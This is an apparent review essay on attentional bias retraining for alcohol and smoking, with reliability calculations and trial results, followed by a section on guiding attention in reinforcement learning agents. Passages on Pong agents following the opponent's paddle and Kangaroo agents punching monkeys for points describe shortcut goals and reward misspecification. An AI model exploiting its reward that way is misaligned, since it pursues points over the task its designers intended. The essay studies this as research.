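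Even with careful timing, the score does not separate engagement, how quickly attention goes to a cue, from disengagement, how easily it leaves. A fast response to an arrow behind the beer could reflect quick engagement or slow disengagement. Heitmann, Jonker and de Jong (2021), in *A Promising Candidate to Reliably Index Attentional Bias Toward Alcohol Cues*, worked on a search task meant to separate the two. People look at a grid of pictures and say whether one of them is the odd one out. Finding an alcohol picture unusually quickly among other pictures suggests fast engagement, while being slow to find another picture among alcohol pictures suggests difficulty disengaging. The difference matters for treatment because teaching people to look away sooner may not stop them from noticing the bottle.

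Other forms of training give people more practice at controlling their attention:

- **Attention control training** begins with single pictures. People name the colour of the background, then the colour of an outline, while ignoring what the picture shows. Finally, they see an alcohol picture and a neutral one together and name the outline colour of the neutral one.
- **Search-based training** has people find a neutral or positive picture among several unwanted ones. In the version that Heitmann and colleagues tested in 2021, eight pictures bounce around the screen, and people follow the only neutral one with the mouse. From time to time it turns into a picture of alcohol or cannabis, and they have to leave it and find the new neutral picture.
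- **Gaze-contingent training** uses an eye tracker, so the program can respond to where people actually look. One version, developed for social anxiety, plays music only while people look at neutral faces. This adds a reward for looking, so it is a less pure case of changing attention alone.

### Why the bias score is unreliable

The bias score is a small difference between two large numbers. People who are fast in one condition are also fast in the other, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of the stable differences between people and leaves much of the random error. If both averages have reliability ρ and similar spread, and they correlate with each other at *r*, the reliability of their difference is

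$$\rho_{\text{difference}}=\frac{\rho-r}{1-r}.$$

If two average response times each have a reliability of 0.98 and correlate at 0.975, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.2. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Augments the Effects of Gamified, Mobile Attention Bias Modification* shows this problem in data on attention to angry faces. Between odd and even trials in the first test, average response times correlated at 0.96 or more, but bias scores correlated at only 0.06.

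Jones, Christiansen and Field (2018), in *Failed Attempts to Improve the Reliability of the Alcohol Visual Probe Task*, reanalysed three data sets and collected two more, varying the layout, the pictures and the treatment of unusually slow or fast responses. No version of the task reached the usual standard of 0.70 for consistency within a session, although a few came close, including one that used pictures of each person's favourite drink (0.63). In the first new experiment, 57 of 67 people came back about a week later, and their two bias scores never correlated above about 0.30. Tracking eye movements did not solve the reliability problem either.

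Some of this instability could be real, if attentional bias changes from day to day or moment to moment. So Jones and colleagues also compared neighbouring trials to look for short bursts of bias. These scores were somewhat more stable, with correlations of up to about 0.45 between sessions in the first experiment. But random variation in response times also produces apparent bursts, so some of this stability may arise because some people's response times consistently vary more than others'.

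Because the bias score is unreliable, the link between attention and craving may look weaker than it is. If the bias score had a reliability of 0.3 and the craving questionnaire 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of about 0.29. Direct measures of attention correlate more strongly with craving, which fits this explanation. But Jones and colleagues point out that an earlier study with acceptable reliability found no link with craving or alcohol use, so better measurement may not reveal a strong link.

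As with value-driven capture, an unreliable measure of bias can still reveal an effect of training in group averages. *A Pictorial Dot Probe Task to Assess Food-Related Attentional Bias in Youth* explains that a task can be good at comparing groups because people within each group respond alike, which also makes it bad at ranking those people. But to test whether training reduces drinking by changing attention, researchers need to know whether the people whose bias fell most also came to drink less. If measured changes in bias have a reliability of 0.2, their correlation with changes in drinking should not exceed about 0.45, even if the change in attention were the entire cause. A trial could easily miss a weaker effect. Low reliability would also make it hard to identify patients who start with a strong bias.

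### The first laboratory experiments

One of the first experiments to retrain attention to a drug, in 2005, involved 40 heavy social drinkers. In a single session of 896 trials, half the drinkers were trained to direct their attention towards pictures of alcohol and half to direct it away. Their attentional bias scores changed in the intended directions. In what they were told was a taste test, they could then drink as much as they liked from a glass of beer and a glass of orange juice. The group trained towards alcohol drank more beer than the group trained away from it.

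The two groups differed by 1.27 standard deviations in attentional bias, 0.62 in beer consumption and 0.42 in the urge to drink. With 20 people per group, the 95% interval for beer consumption runs from roughly 0 to 1.25, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The urge to drink rose in the group trained towards alcohol and did not change in the other group, but Heitmann and colleagues' 2018 review lists the experiment as having no effect on craving. The two accounts may be compatible, because the urge can rise in one group without the groups differing significantly, and a difference of 0.42 would be far from significant in a sample this small.

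The study also had no untrained group, so the beer result could mean that training towards alcohol increased drinking, that training away from it reduced drinking, or both. The craving results suggest that training towards alcohol increased drinking, but a treatment needs training away from alcohol to reduce it.

In 2007, the same laboratory ran a larger experiment that added a control group, with 20 heavy drinkers in each of the three groups. They did 960 training trials with 15 pairs of pictures, and the researchers tested them on those and on 15 other pairs. Training towards alcohol increased the bias for both sets. Training away from alcohol reduced the bias for the trained pictures, though the change was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and unexpectedly increased it for the others. The researchers suggest that the untrained pictures attracted attention because they were relatively new.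 But they were just as new to the control group, whose bias did not change.

Training had no detectable effect on three other tests:

- naming the ink colour of alcohol-related words
- spotting a change in a flickering picture of alcoholic and other items
- moving a cartoon figure towards or away from alcohol.

People may therefore have simply learned where to expect the arrow. The researchers think this unlikely because craving also rose in the group trained towards alcohol. However, it rose only among the 16 of those 20 people who could describe or recognise the rule. These 16 may have begun attending to alcohol deliberately once they noticed the pattern, or reported more craving because they thought the experimenters expected it. People's beliefs about the purpose of the experiment did not affect the results, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

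The beer result did not replicate. Beer made up 43.0% of what people drank after training towards alcohol, 42.4% after training away from it and 43.7% in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference between the two trained groups runs from about −11 to +12 percentage points, which does not quite rule out an effect as large as the one in 2005, about 11 points. Averaging the two experiments gives an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero.

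Other single-session experiments in the 2018 review also had mixed results. In 2007, Schoenmakers and colleagues trained male students who drank heavily and compared them with a control group, 106 people in all. Afterwards, the trained students had a smaller bias for the pictures they had practised with, but not for new ones, and the training did not affect their craving or choice of drinks. In 2008, Attwood and colleagues trained 54 smokers to direct their attention either towards smoking pictures or away from them. Training attention away reduced the bias, but craving differed between the groups only among men. In 2010, McHugh and colleagues found no change in bias or craving among 64 smokers.

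The transfer problem is serious for practical use because the bottles a drinker sees outside the laboratory differ from those in the training pictures. But these experiments may underestimate what training can do. Neither of the two experiments with a taste test found clear signs of an attentional bias before training, so there may have been little to reduce. *A Neurophysiological and Behavioral Assessment of Interventions Targeting Attention Bias* gives a similar explanation for why attention training alone failed to reduce the bias of binge drinkers. Most volunteers in the early experiments were also not seeking treatment, and they had only one session of practice. Clinical trials have since tested repeated training in patients who wanted to change.

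## What the clinical trials of attention retraining found

Most clinical trials of attention training found little or no benefit, but the largest found that patients who had done some training were more likely to succeed.

### Pooled results

*The Effectiveness of Cognitive Bias Modification Interventions for Substance Addictions* (Cristea, Kok and Cuijpers, 2016) pooled 25 randomised trials of cognitive bias modification, a family of computer exercises that includes attention training. Eighteen of the trials were on alcohol and seven on smoking. Twelve of the 25 trained attention. Eight used approach bias modification, in which people repeatedly push pictures of the drug away, usually with a joystick. The other five trained people to withhold a response or to interpret things differently.

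The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour training.

| Type of training | Bias | Addiction outcomes | Craving | Addiction outcomes at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.60 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32) |
| Attention | 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.18) | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.16) | 0.10 (−0.20 to 0.40) |
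| Approach | 0.46 (0.12 to 0.81) | 0.07 (−0.08 to 0.23) | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.28) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.36) |

An effect of 0.60 means that the average trained person had less bias than about 73% of the control group. For addiction outcomes just after training, the equivalent figure is 53%, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit at follow-up, on average six months later, is statistically significant only when the analysis includes approach training. Only four trials followed people up after attention training, and the interval for their combined effect ranges from some harm to a moderate benefit.

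These averages are a poor guide to what attention training does for patients. Six of the twelve attention trials were single-session laboratory experiments that measured craving but not everyday drinking or smoking. Cristea and colleagues counted craving as an addiction outcome, so the 0.03 average partly reflects how much heavy drinkers and smokers wanted a drink or a cigarette a few minutes after one session.

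The trials were also of low quality. Cristea and colleagues checked each one for five safeguards, such as concealing from participants which group they were in. Trials with more safeguards tended to report smaller benefits, by about 0.11 standard deviations per safeguard for addiction outcomes and 0.17 for craving.

Boffo, Zerhouni and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Bias Modification for Behavior Change in Alcohol and Smoking Addiction*, included only trials whose participants knew that the aim was to change their drinking or smoking. They found 14 such trials and obtained the individual records of all 2,435 participants. Eight of the trials included attention training and seven included approach training.

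In this analysis, training reduced bias by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.41), less than half the earlier estimate. The estimated reduction in drinking or smoking was 0.19, but the interval includes zero (−0.23 to 0.58). For relapse, the difference in log odds was −0.27 (−0.68 to 0.22). If 50% of patients relapse without training, this implies that about 43% would relapse with it (34% to 55%). A reduction of seven percentage points would be well worth having from a cheap computer exercise, but the results of these trials are too imprecise to distinguish it from no effect.

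The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which favoured no effect by about 3 to 1 for substance use and 2 to 1 for relapse. The 3 to 1 figure probably understates the case for a small benefit. The model assigned a 50% prior probability to average effects larger than one standard deviation, which few people would expect from this kind of training. With that prior, a true effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from no effect.

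### Three trials in treatment settings

In 2021, Heitmann and colleagues reported a trial of the training with bouncing pictures among Dutch outpatients with alcohol or cannabis use disorder. They randomly assigned 169 people, 142 of whom completed the first assessment. All were due to have cognitive behavioural therapy. Half were assigned to add attention training at home, a quarter to add a placebo version, and a quarter to have therapy alone. In the placebo version, people watched all eight pictures equally and clicked on any that turned green. Sessions lasted ten minutes and were daily at first, then weekly. Therapists asked patients to train at the time of day when their craving was usually strongest.

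Patients in the training group used alcohol or cannabis on 17.9 days in the month before treatment, 7.7 days by the end of treatment, and 9.0 days a year later. The figures for the two control groups combined were 20.2, 9.1 and 12.7. Over the whole period, the training group improved by about 1.5 days more than the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). About 38% of the training group reported no relapse, compared with 35% of the controls. Craving did not differ significantly between the groups either.

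The training had no detectable effect on attentional bias, but the researchers might have missed one. Patients gave wrong answers on 38% of trials in the first attention test, and the two halves of the test often gave different results. More than half the data on substance use were missing a year after treatment, so the researchers estimated them statistically. Patients in the training group completed 12 sessions on average, though some did none. Limiting the analysis to people who had done at least six sessions did not change the result.

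Begh, Munafò and colleagues (2015), in *Lack of attentional retraining effects in cigarette smokers attempting cessation*, tested 118 people at stop-smoking clinics in the UK. Everyone received nicotine patches and weekly support. Half did five weekly sessions of attention training, starting a week before they quit, and the other half did the ordinary visual probe task. Four weeks after the quit date, people in the two groups were equally likely to be abstinent, with a risk ratio of 1.00 (0.70 to 1.43). Changes in craving did not differ either (p = 0.89).

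These smokers had little or no attentional bias before training. They responded 3 milliseconds faster when the probe replaced a smoking picture, with an interval from −2 to 9. After training, their bias was 9 milliseconds lower than the placebo group's (−2 to 20), but the difference was not significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 26 milliseconds, because a change of that size had accompanied a change in craving in a laboratory study. Since the upper limit of 20 is below 26, they can be fairly confident that the training had a smaller effect on attention than they had hoped.

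The most favourable evidence comes from *Relapse prevention in abstinent alcoholics by cognitive bias modification* (Rinck and colleagues, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 1,405 alcohol-dependent inpatients to six sessions of attention training, six of approach training, three of each, six of sham training, or no training. All the patients also received the clinic's regular treatment. A year later, the success rate was on average 8.4 percentage points higher with real training than with sham or no training, or about one extra success for every 12 patients trained. The researchers concluded that attention training, approach training and the combination all helped.

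If about half of patients succeed, 8.4 points equals roughly 0.19 standard deviations. That is close to the follow-up effect in Cristea and colleagues' analysis and well within Boffo and colleagues' interval for relapse. The smaller trials could easily have missed an effect of this size, so they do not contradict this result.

It is less clear that the training worked by changing attention. The researchers had bias scores for about half the patients. Each type of training had only a small effect on the bias it targeted, and this effect was significant only for the combined training. The change in bias did not significantly explain who succeeded.

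### Training by phone

Phones could let people train wherever they are tempted. *Smartphone-Delivered Attentional Bias Modification Training for Mental Health* (Banire, Orr and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers with 24,503 participants, nearly 23,000 from a single study of anxiety. Only three of the papers dealt with alcohol or other substances. Symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations after real training and by 0.38 after placebo training. Attentional bias fell by 0.17 standard deviations after real training and barely changed after placebo.

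Banire and colleagues conclude that both versions are valuable, but their figures compare people before and after training. People often seek help when they feel at their worst and then improve anyway, so these figures do not show that either version helped. The results also give no sign that reducing attentional bias reduced symptoms, because symptoms fell at least as much in the groups whose bias hardly changed.

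Results from smokers are sparse and conflicting. According to *A Smartphone App for Attentional Bias Retraining in Smokers*, a 2014 trial by Kerst and colleagues, in which 65 participants did 21 sessions, found that a week of training reduced attentional bias and craving. The app study found no benefit for bias, craving or smoking, but it was a very small pilot.

### Did the training change attention?

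Supporters of attention training can argue that many of the failed trials never tested the theory. A trial in which the training does not change attention cannot show whether changing attention would reduce drinking. The table compares five trials on this point.

| Trial | Participants | Effect on measured bias | Effect on addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2010 | 43 alcohol patients | Reduced | Later relapse |
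| Kerst and colleagues, 2014 | 65 smokers | Reduced | Less craving |
| Begh and colleagues | 118 smokers trying to quit | None detected | None detected |
| Heitmann and colleagues, 2021 | 142 outpatients | None detected | None detected |
| Rinck and colleagues | 1,405 alcohol inpatients | Small | More successes after a year |

In the 2010 trial, patients did five sessions of attention training, while a control group sorted the same pictures into categories. The training group left treatment earlier and, according to *Effectiveness of Attentional Bias Modification Combined With Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, relapsed more than a month later than the control group.

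The first four trials fit the idea that training helps when it changes attention, but the two successful ones were small, and small trials with disappointing results may go unpublished. Cristea and colleagues compared 19 trials and found that those with larger effects on bias did not have reliably larger effects on addiction. The slope relating the two effects was 0.18, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.44.

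They see this as a reason to doubt that changes in bias lead to clinical benefits, but it is weak evidence. If the change in bias produced the whole average effect on addiction, the slope would be about 0.08 divided by 0.60, or 0.13. Both 0.13 and zero are well within the interval.

The inpatient trial is harder to explain with the theory, because the patients benefited even though their measured bias changed only slightly. The training may have worked in some other way, perhaps by giving patients practice at responding to alcohol differently or by making their treatment seem more credible. Or a change in attention may have caused the benefit, and the bias scores may have been too unreliable to show the link.

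### Is attentional bias only a symptom?

Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the pooled results. Attention training greatly reduced bias scores but had no detectable effect on craving, as one would expect if craving causes attentional bias but not the reverse.

The known correlation between the two gives a rough idea of how much craving should have fallen. Suppose that bias causes craving and this accounts for the entire correlation of 0.15, and that bias scores have a reliability of 0.3. If training reduces bias by 0.65 standard deviations, craving should fall by about

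$$\frac{0.15}{0.3}\times 0.65\approx 0.33$$

standard deviations. Dividing by the reliability corrects for random error in the bias scores. The measured effect on craving was −0.01, and its interval extends only to 0.16. So if training really changed attention this much, attention probably causes no more than about half of the correlation. Without the correction for random error, the predicted fall would be only 0.10, which the trials could not rule out.

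The bias scores may overstate how much attention changed, because most trials measured bias with the same task they used for training. Participants may have improved at the task without looking at bottles any differently elsewhere. Researchers asked participants about the purpose of the task in 14 trials, and in 7 of those, more than half had worked it out.

Cristea and colleagues suggest that this kind of practice could explain their results. But trials with a single session changed bias by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for trials with several sessions, which is puzzling because more practice should strengthen a learned response. Timing may explain the difference, since the single-session trials tested people immediately after training, while several of the longer trials tested them days or weeks later. If the effect fades that quickly, attention training does poorly on the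 persistence test, whether or not it changed what people wanted.

None of these trials gives a clean test of the symptom theory. Researchers would have to show, using a different task or eye tracking, that attention had changed and stayed changed, and then find no effect on relapse in a trial large enough to detect one.

### Students, patients and sham training

Boffo and colleagues argue that pooling laboratory experiments with clinical trials makes the treatment look worse than it is, because the two address different questions. A student who does not want to drink less may have no reason to act on a small change in attention, while a patient who is trying to stop might benefit from it. The inpatient trial is consistent with this argument, as are Cristea and colleagues' follow-up results, which show an effect of 0.19 for patients (0.04 to 0.34) and 0.09 for other drinkers and smokers (−0.28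 to 0.46), although the difference is far from significant.

The smokers at the UK clinics and the Dutch outpatients also wanted to change, so wanting to change is evidently not enough. Patients may also have less attentional bias to remove. *Attentional bias for alcohol-related cues in a clinical setting* (2026) cites a review that often found the bias in people with milder drinking problems, but found it weak or absent in people with alcohol use disorder. It also notes that recent meta-analyses found little or no effect of training on either the bias or clinical outcomes.

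Sham training may also help people, which would hide a benefit of real training. In Boffo and colleagues' analysis, people who completed more trials were less likely to relapse. For each standard deviation of extra trials, the odds of relapse were 82% lower in the control groups and 57% lower in the training groups. The researchers suggest that people who do sham training may learn to ignore the drug because they see it repeatedly while concentrating on something else.

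This analysis has serious problems. Nobody randomly assigned people to finish more sessions, and those who persist with a dull computer task may also be better at persisting with abstinence. Some control groups had no training, so a low number of training trials sometimes reflects a different kind of control group.

Trials that compare real training with both sham training and no training give better evidence. In *Mobile phone-based approach bias retraining for smokers seeking abstinence* (2023), 131 smokers did real approach bias retraining, sham training or no training for two weeks. Real training cut cigarette use more than no training did. But nicotine dependence fell more with either kind of training than with none, and sham training reduced the smokers' drinking more.

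Other trials do not support the idea that sham training helps. The Dutch outpatients who did sham training used alcohol or cannabis about as often as those who had only therapy, although both groups were small. A 2011 trial of approach training with 214 alcohol-dependent inpatients also found no difference between sham training and no training. In the largest trial, real training did better than either sham training or no training. Sham training may have some benefit, but that benefit is unlikely to be the main reason attention training so often seems not to work.

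### Pushing alcohol away

Support for approach training is stronger. *A tool in a toolbox* (2026) reports that several double-blind trials found fewer relapses when patients in residential treatment also did approach training. Australian and German guidelines now recommend it for these patients.

In one version of approach training, patients push a joystick when they see alcohol and pull it when they see a soft drink. They have to notice the alcohol to do this, so they are practising a different response to it rather than learning to look away. If approach training works and attention training does not, changing how people respond to a cue would seem to matter more than changing how much they notice it.

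The evidence for such a difference is thin, though. In Cristea and colleagues' follow-up results, the effects of the two types did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Boffo and colleagues found no reliable difference either. The inpatient trial is the best comparison because its patients were randomly assigned to one type or the other in the same clinic. Both types appeared to help. Cristea and colleagues also warn that most trials with follow-up results came from one research group, so independent replication matters.

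Researchers have also been moving approach training onto phones. *A tool in a toolbox* describes a Dutch and an Australian app trial, each with at least 1,000 people, most of whom were not in treatment. In both trials, weekly drinking fell by about eight standard drinks after three or four weeks. As with the attention apps, these are changes over time in people who chose to use an app, so some might have cut down anyway. *Smartphone-Based Approach-Avoidance Bias Modification for Alcohol Stimuli* (Morgenstern, Pietsch and colleagues, September 2026) describes early tests of an app that records how people move the phone.

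### What continued reward would predict

A drug keeps rewarding people for as long as they use it, and people learn to attend to what rewards them. Each drink may therefore help restore the attention to alcohol that retraining has reduced. If so, the effects of retraining should last longest in people who stop drinking completely and fade in those who only cut down.

Boffo and colleagues found some sign of a benefit when the goal was abstinence, but no reliable benefit when it was to cut down. Heitmann and colleagues suggest this may partly explain their own result, since some of their patients wanted to stop and others wanted to drink or smoke less. They had not recorded each patient's goal, so they could not check.

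The two estimates are about the same size. A difference of −0.27 in the log odds of relapse equals about 0.15 standard deviations, and the effect on the amount people drank or smoked was 0.19. Neither is reliably different from zero. The alcohol trials that measured relapse studied patients in treatment, while those that measured consumption recruited drinkers from the community or online, so any difference between the estimates might have nothing to do with continued reward.

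Begh and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction by checking whether attention training affected bias differently in smokers who stayed abstinent and those who did not. They found no significant difference (p = 0.29), but the training had so little effect overall that continued smoking had little to undo. The patches also supplied nicotine to everyone, including people who had given up cigarettes.

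Abstinence removes the competing reward, but it does not erase what a person has already learned about alcohol. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, training people to look away from bottles could help preserve the bottles' learned value. Sham training might reduce that value, because people keep looking at pictures of alcohol without getting a drink. This could explain why sham training sometimes seems to help, though the effect cannot have been very strong in the inpatient trial, where real training did better.

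A trial could test these predictions by comparing real, sham and no training, recording each patient's goal, and tracking their eye movements for several months. If continued reward undoes the training, attention should return to alcohol after patients start drinking again, but not in those who stay abstinent. If attention returns before patients drink, that would suggest a different cause, such as the training wearing off or craving returning by itself.

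## Restricting or guiding attention while an agent is trained

Researchers who train artificial agents can remove an object from everything an agent receives throughout training while leaving the reward unchanged. Clinicians, by contrast, cannot stop patients from noticing bottles or control how rewarding a drink is. Researchers can also use less drastic methods, such as removing an image's background, limiting how much of the image the agent uses, or directing the agent's attention to where people look.

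### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

To win at Pong, an agent has to keep its paddle level with the ball. The game's built-in opponent does the same, moving up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded positions in every tenth frame. They found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent could therefore follow either the ball or the opponent's paddle and earn almost the same reward.

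The researchers found out which cue agents use by building an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw image. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the distance between the two paddles, and a small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a distance is more than 15 pixels. In their Pong example, the decision depended on the difference in height between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

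Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The readable agents and ordinary image-based agents both dropped to the level of random play, although they could still see the ball.

To correct this, the researchers trained new agents with the opponent deleted from the list of objects. These agents learned to win without ever perceiving the opponent, using steep shots that it had trouble reaching. They also played well when the opponent was invisible, but this was guaranteed because their input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. The researchers also deleted colours and several other features, so differences from the original agents may not be due only to the missing opponent, but none of those features is an obvious substitute for the opponent's position.

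It is harder to tell whether the agents' goal changed. An agent that plays at random when the opponent disappears has lost a capability, but it may still have been pursuing the ball. A better conflict test is a version of the game in which the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so the agent can see the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights. In later experiments, agents that received a similar list of objects lost every point in this version. That result would be expected if they stayed level with the motionless paddle, but the scores do not show where their own paddles were. If they did follow the opponent competently, then by a behavioural definition staying level with it was their goal, and deleting the opponent gave the new agents a different goal under the same reward.

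The new agents never see the opponent again, so it is also unclear whether their behaviour would persist if the opponent were restored to their input and training continued. An effect like blocking should protect the new behaviour at first, since the agent can already use the ball to decide where to go, which leaves little error to learn from. But if the flickering makes the ball slightly less reliable, tracking the opponent's paddle would still help a little, and continued reward might gradually restore the old habit.

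### Why the saliency maps looked right

Saliency maps of the image-based agents had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were trying to get the ball past their opponent.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, made saliency maps by the blurring method, scoring each point (*i*, *j*) of an image *I* by

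$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j))\big\rVert^2,$$

where Φ blurs the image around that point and π<sub>u</sub> is the list of numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities. A high score means that the area affects the network, but not how. In Pong, blurring the ball might change when the agent moves, while the opponent's paddle determines where it goes. Both would light up on the map.

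Guo and colleagues compared maps like these with a model of where expert players look in six Atari games. The agents' maps became more like human attention during training, with the correlation rising from 0.17 to 0.32, and this similarity closely tracked the agents' scores. Maps from agents trained with different random seeds also agreed, with an average correlation of 0.92.

None of this would have exposed the Pong agents' shortcut. People presumably look at the ball and paddles too, so a map that highlights all three would seem reassuringly human. Agreement between seeds shows that the maps are repeatable, but agents that all learned the same shortcut would also produce similar maps. More than half of the final similarity to human attention existed before training, probably because untrained networks respond to conspicuous objects. Guo and colleagues point out that human gaze is also an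 imperfect standard, because people can track things without looking at them.

Maps can still reflect real differences between agents. When Guo and colleagues trained Breakout agents to give much more weight to distant rewards, the maps shifted from the ball to the display of remaining lives, which is plausible because lives matter only in the long run. But the Pong case supports Atrey, Clary and Jensen's advice to test hypotheses drawn from maps by changing the game. The maps there did not even suggest the right hypothesis, which came from reading the decision tree.

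### When the reward favours the wrong goal

Deleting an object worked in Pong because an agent that follows the ball can earn just as much as one that follows the opponent. The Atari game Kangaroo is different. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, but punching monkeys earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch.

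Here, Delfosse and colleagues had to add a reward for moving towards the joey, left or right depending on the floor, and for moving up. Agents trained with this reward completed the level, while the other agents earned fairly high scores without completing it. The original problem was reward misspecification, since the agents were doing what the points encouraged.

Hiding the monkeys from the agent would probably not have been enough to stop it from punching them. It would still earn points for punching, so it might learn to punch wherever monkeys usually appear. It would also be worse at avoiding them. Restricting attention could make the rewarded behaviour harder to learn, but further training would keep pushing the agent back towards it.

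Adding a reward has its own risks. In a skiing game, the researchers rewarded agents for their position relative to the two flags they were supposed to ski between. The agents learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed. In Pong, they also rewarded agents for keeping their paddle close to the height of the ball, and found that these agents did not rely on the opponent. Changing the reward can therefore redirect attention, as deleting an object can. Which method to use may depend on whether it is easier to name the misleading object or to describe the right behaviour without creating a new loophole.

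### Removing only the background

Deleting the opponent requires someone to know that it is the problem. A less targeted method, OCCAM, blacks out everything except the objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested four versions. One keeps each object's appearance, and the others replace the objects with plain boxes, boxes shaded by type, or a separate image for each type. The opponent stays visible in all four. The table shows the agents' scores in Pong, which range from −21 to 21. The researchers trained all the agents only on ordinary Pong.

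| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after its shot | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale image | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects with their own appearance | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Plain boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Separate image for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of objects and positions | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

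All the agents with masked images played perfectly without the opponent, so they must have learned to follow the ball even though they could have followed the opponent. This is arguably better evidence than the deletion experiment, because the new behaviour was not forced on the agents. However, each version had only three training runs, and some results varied widely. With plain boxes, for instance, the interval for the score against the stopping opponent ran from −2 to 20.

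Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents rely on the ball because it bounces off their own paddle, and image networks are good at detecting things that are close together. This could explain why agents given masked images did better than agents given a list of positions, which doesn't show objects next to each other. It does not explain why they also did better than agents given ordinary images, since both use the same kind of network. Pong has very little background, so it is unclear why removing it should matter so much. Without an explanation, it would be risky to count on the same effect in another game.

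Agents can compensate for what they cannot see. In River Raid, another of the games, the player flies a plane along a river without hitting the banks. The masks removed the river from the image, but agents that saw only objects scored about 7,900, the same as agents that saw the full image. They had apparently learned the river's course by playing, which made them more dependent on its usual shape. When the researchers straightened the river, the agents that saw the full image still scored about 6,700, while the masked agents scored only about 2,900.

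In Ms. Pac-Man, agents did better when they couldn't see the maze, which suggests that they had learned its layout too. When the masks hid which way a skier was facing, agents did about as well as before, perhaps because they could work out the direction from a series of frames. An agent can therefore keep using information that someone has tried to remove, if it can reconstruct that information from memory or from other parts of the input. To check for this, researchers need to change the hidden feature itself, as they did with the river.

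### Letting the agent learn what to ignore

Another approach is to limit how much information an agent uses and let training determine which information that is. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, did this with attention weights. Their agent divides the image into patches and passes information between them through attention layers, much as a transformer does with words. For each pair of patches, a learned mask can cut the connection before the softmax, which sets that attention weight to zero. Information can take many routes through the layers, so the researchers count the routes that remain open and add a penalty to the usual training objective,

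$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\Big(\alpha-\frac{\text{open routes}}{\text{possible routes}}\Big)^2 .$$

They set α to 0.05, which pushes the agent to use about 5% of the possible routes. The game's reward does not change.

They tested the method on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. The table shows the average scores in four of the games, with and without the masks.

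| Game | Training levels, no masks | Training levels, masks | New levels, no masks | New levels, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 13.2 | 3.9 | 11.0 |
| Bigfish | 14.4 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| Maze | 5.8 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| CoinRun | 9.7 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Much of the gain that Horsch and colleagues present as better generalisation also appeared on the training levels. In Bigfish, agents with and without the masks kept about 80% of their training score on new levels. In Maze, the masks raised the training score by about 70% but barely helped on new levels. Using fewer connections seems to have made the games easier to learn, and only some of the benefit came from relying on features that transfer better.

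The scores also do not show what the agents were pursuing. In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is at the end of new levels too, so an agent that runs to the end scores as well as one that pursues the coin. The penalty limits how much information an agent uses but does not determine which information, so it might even favour the unintended goal. If the wall at the end is enough to find the way, an agent that ignores the coin needs fewer connections than one that uses both the wall and the coin.

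*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses reward to determine where a simulated robot attends. The system finds moments that look similar to the robot but led to different total rewards, and trains a movable window of attention to focus on whatever distinguishes them. In the best case, this made learning about 2.5 times as efficient. The method helps the robot ignore clutter, but it cannot separate two features that always occur together. If a coin is always in the corner, comparing successes with failures will not show whether the coin or the corner matters. Resolving this ambiguity requires guidance from something other than the reward.

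### Pulling attention towards human gaze

Where people look while performing a task reveals some of what they consider important. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 20 people looked on a camera feed as they controlled robot arms. They collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as putting a cup on a plate, and trained a network to imitate the movements.

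The network divides each camera image into patches and assigns each patch an attention weight *S*. The recorded gaze gives each patch a share *G* of the person's looking. The training objective adds a penalty for the mismatch between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}.$$

The first term measures how well the network imitates the person's movements, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose someone divides their gaze between three patches in shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the network's weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The sum is then 0.83. If the weights change to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum falls to 0.09.

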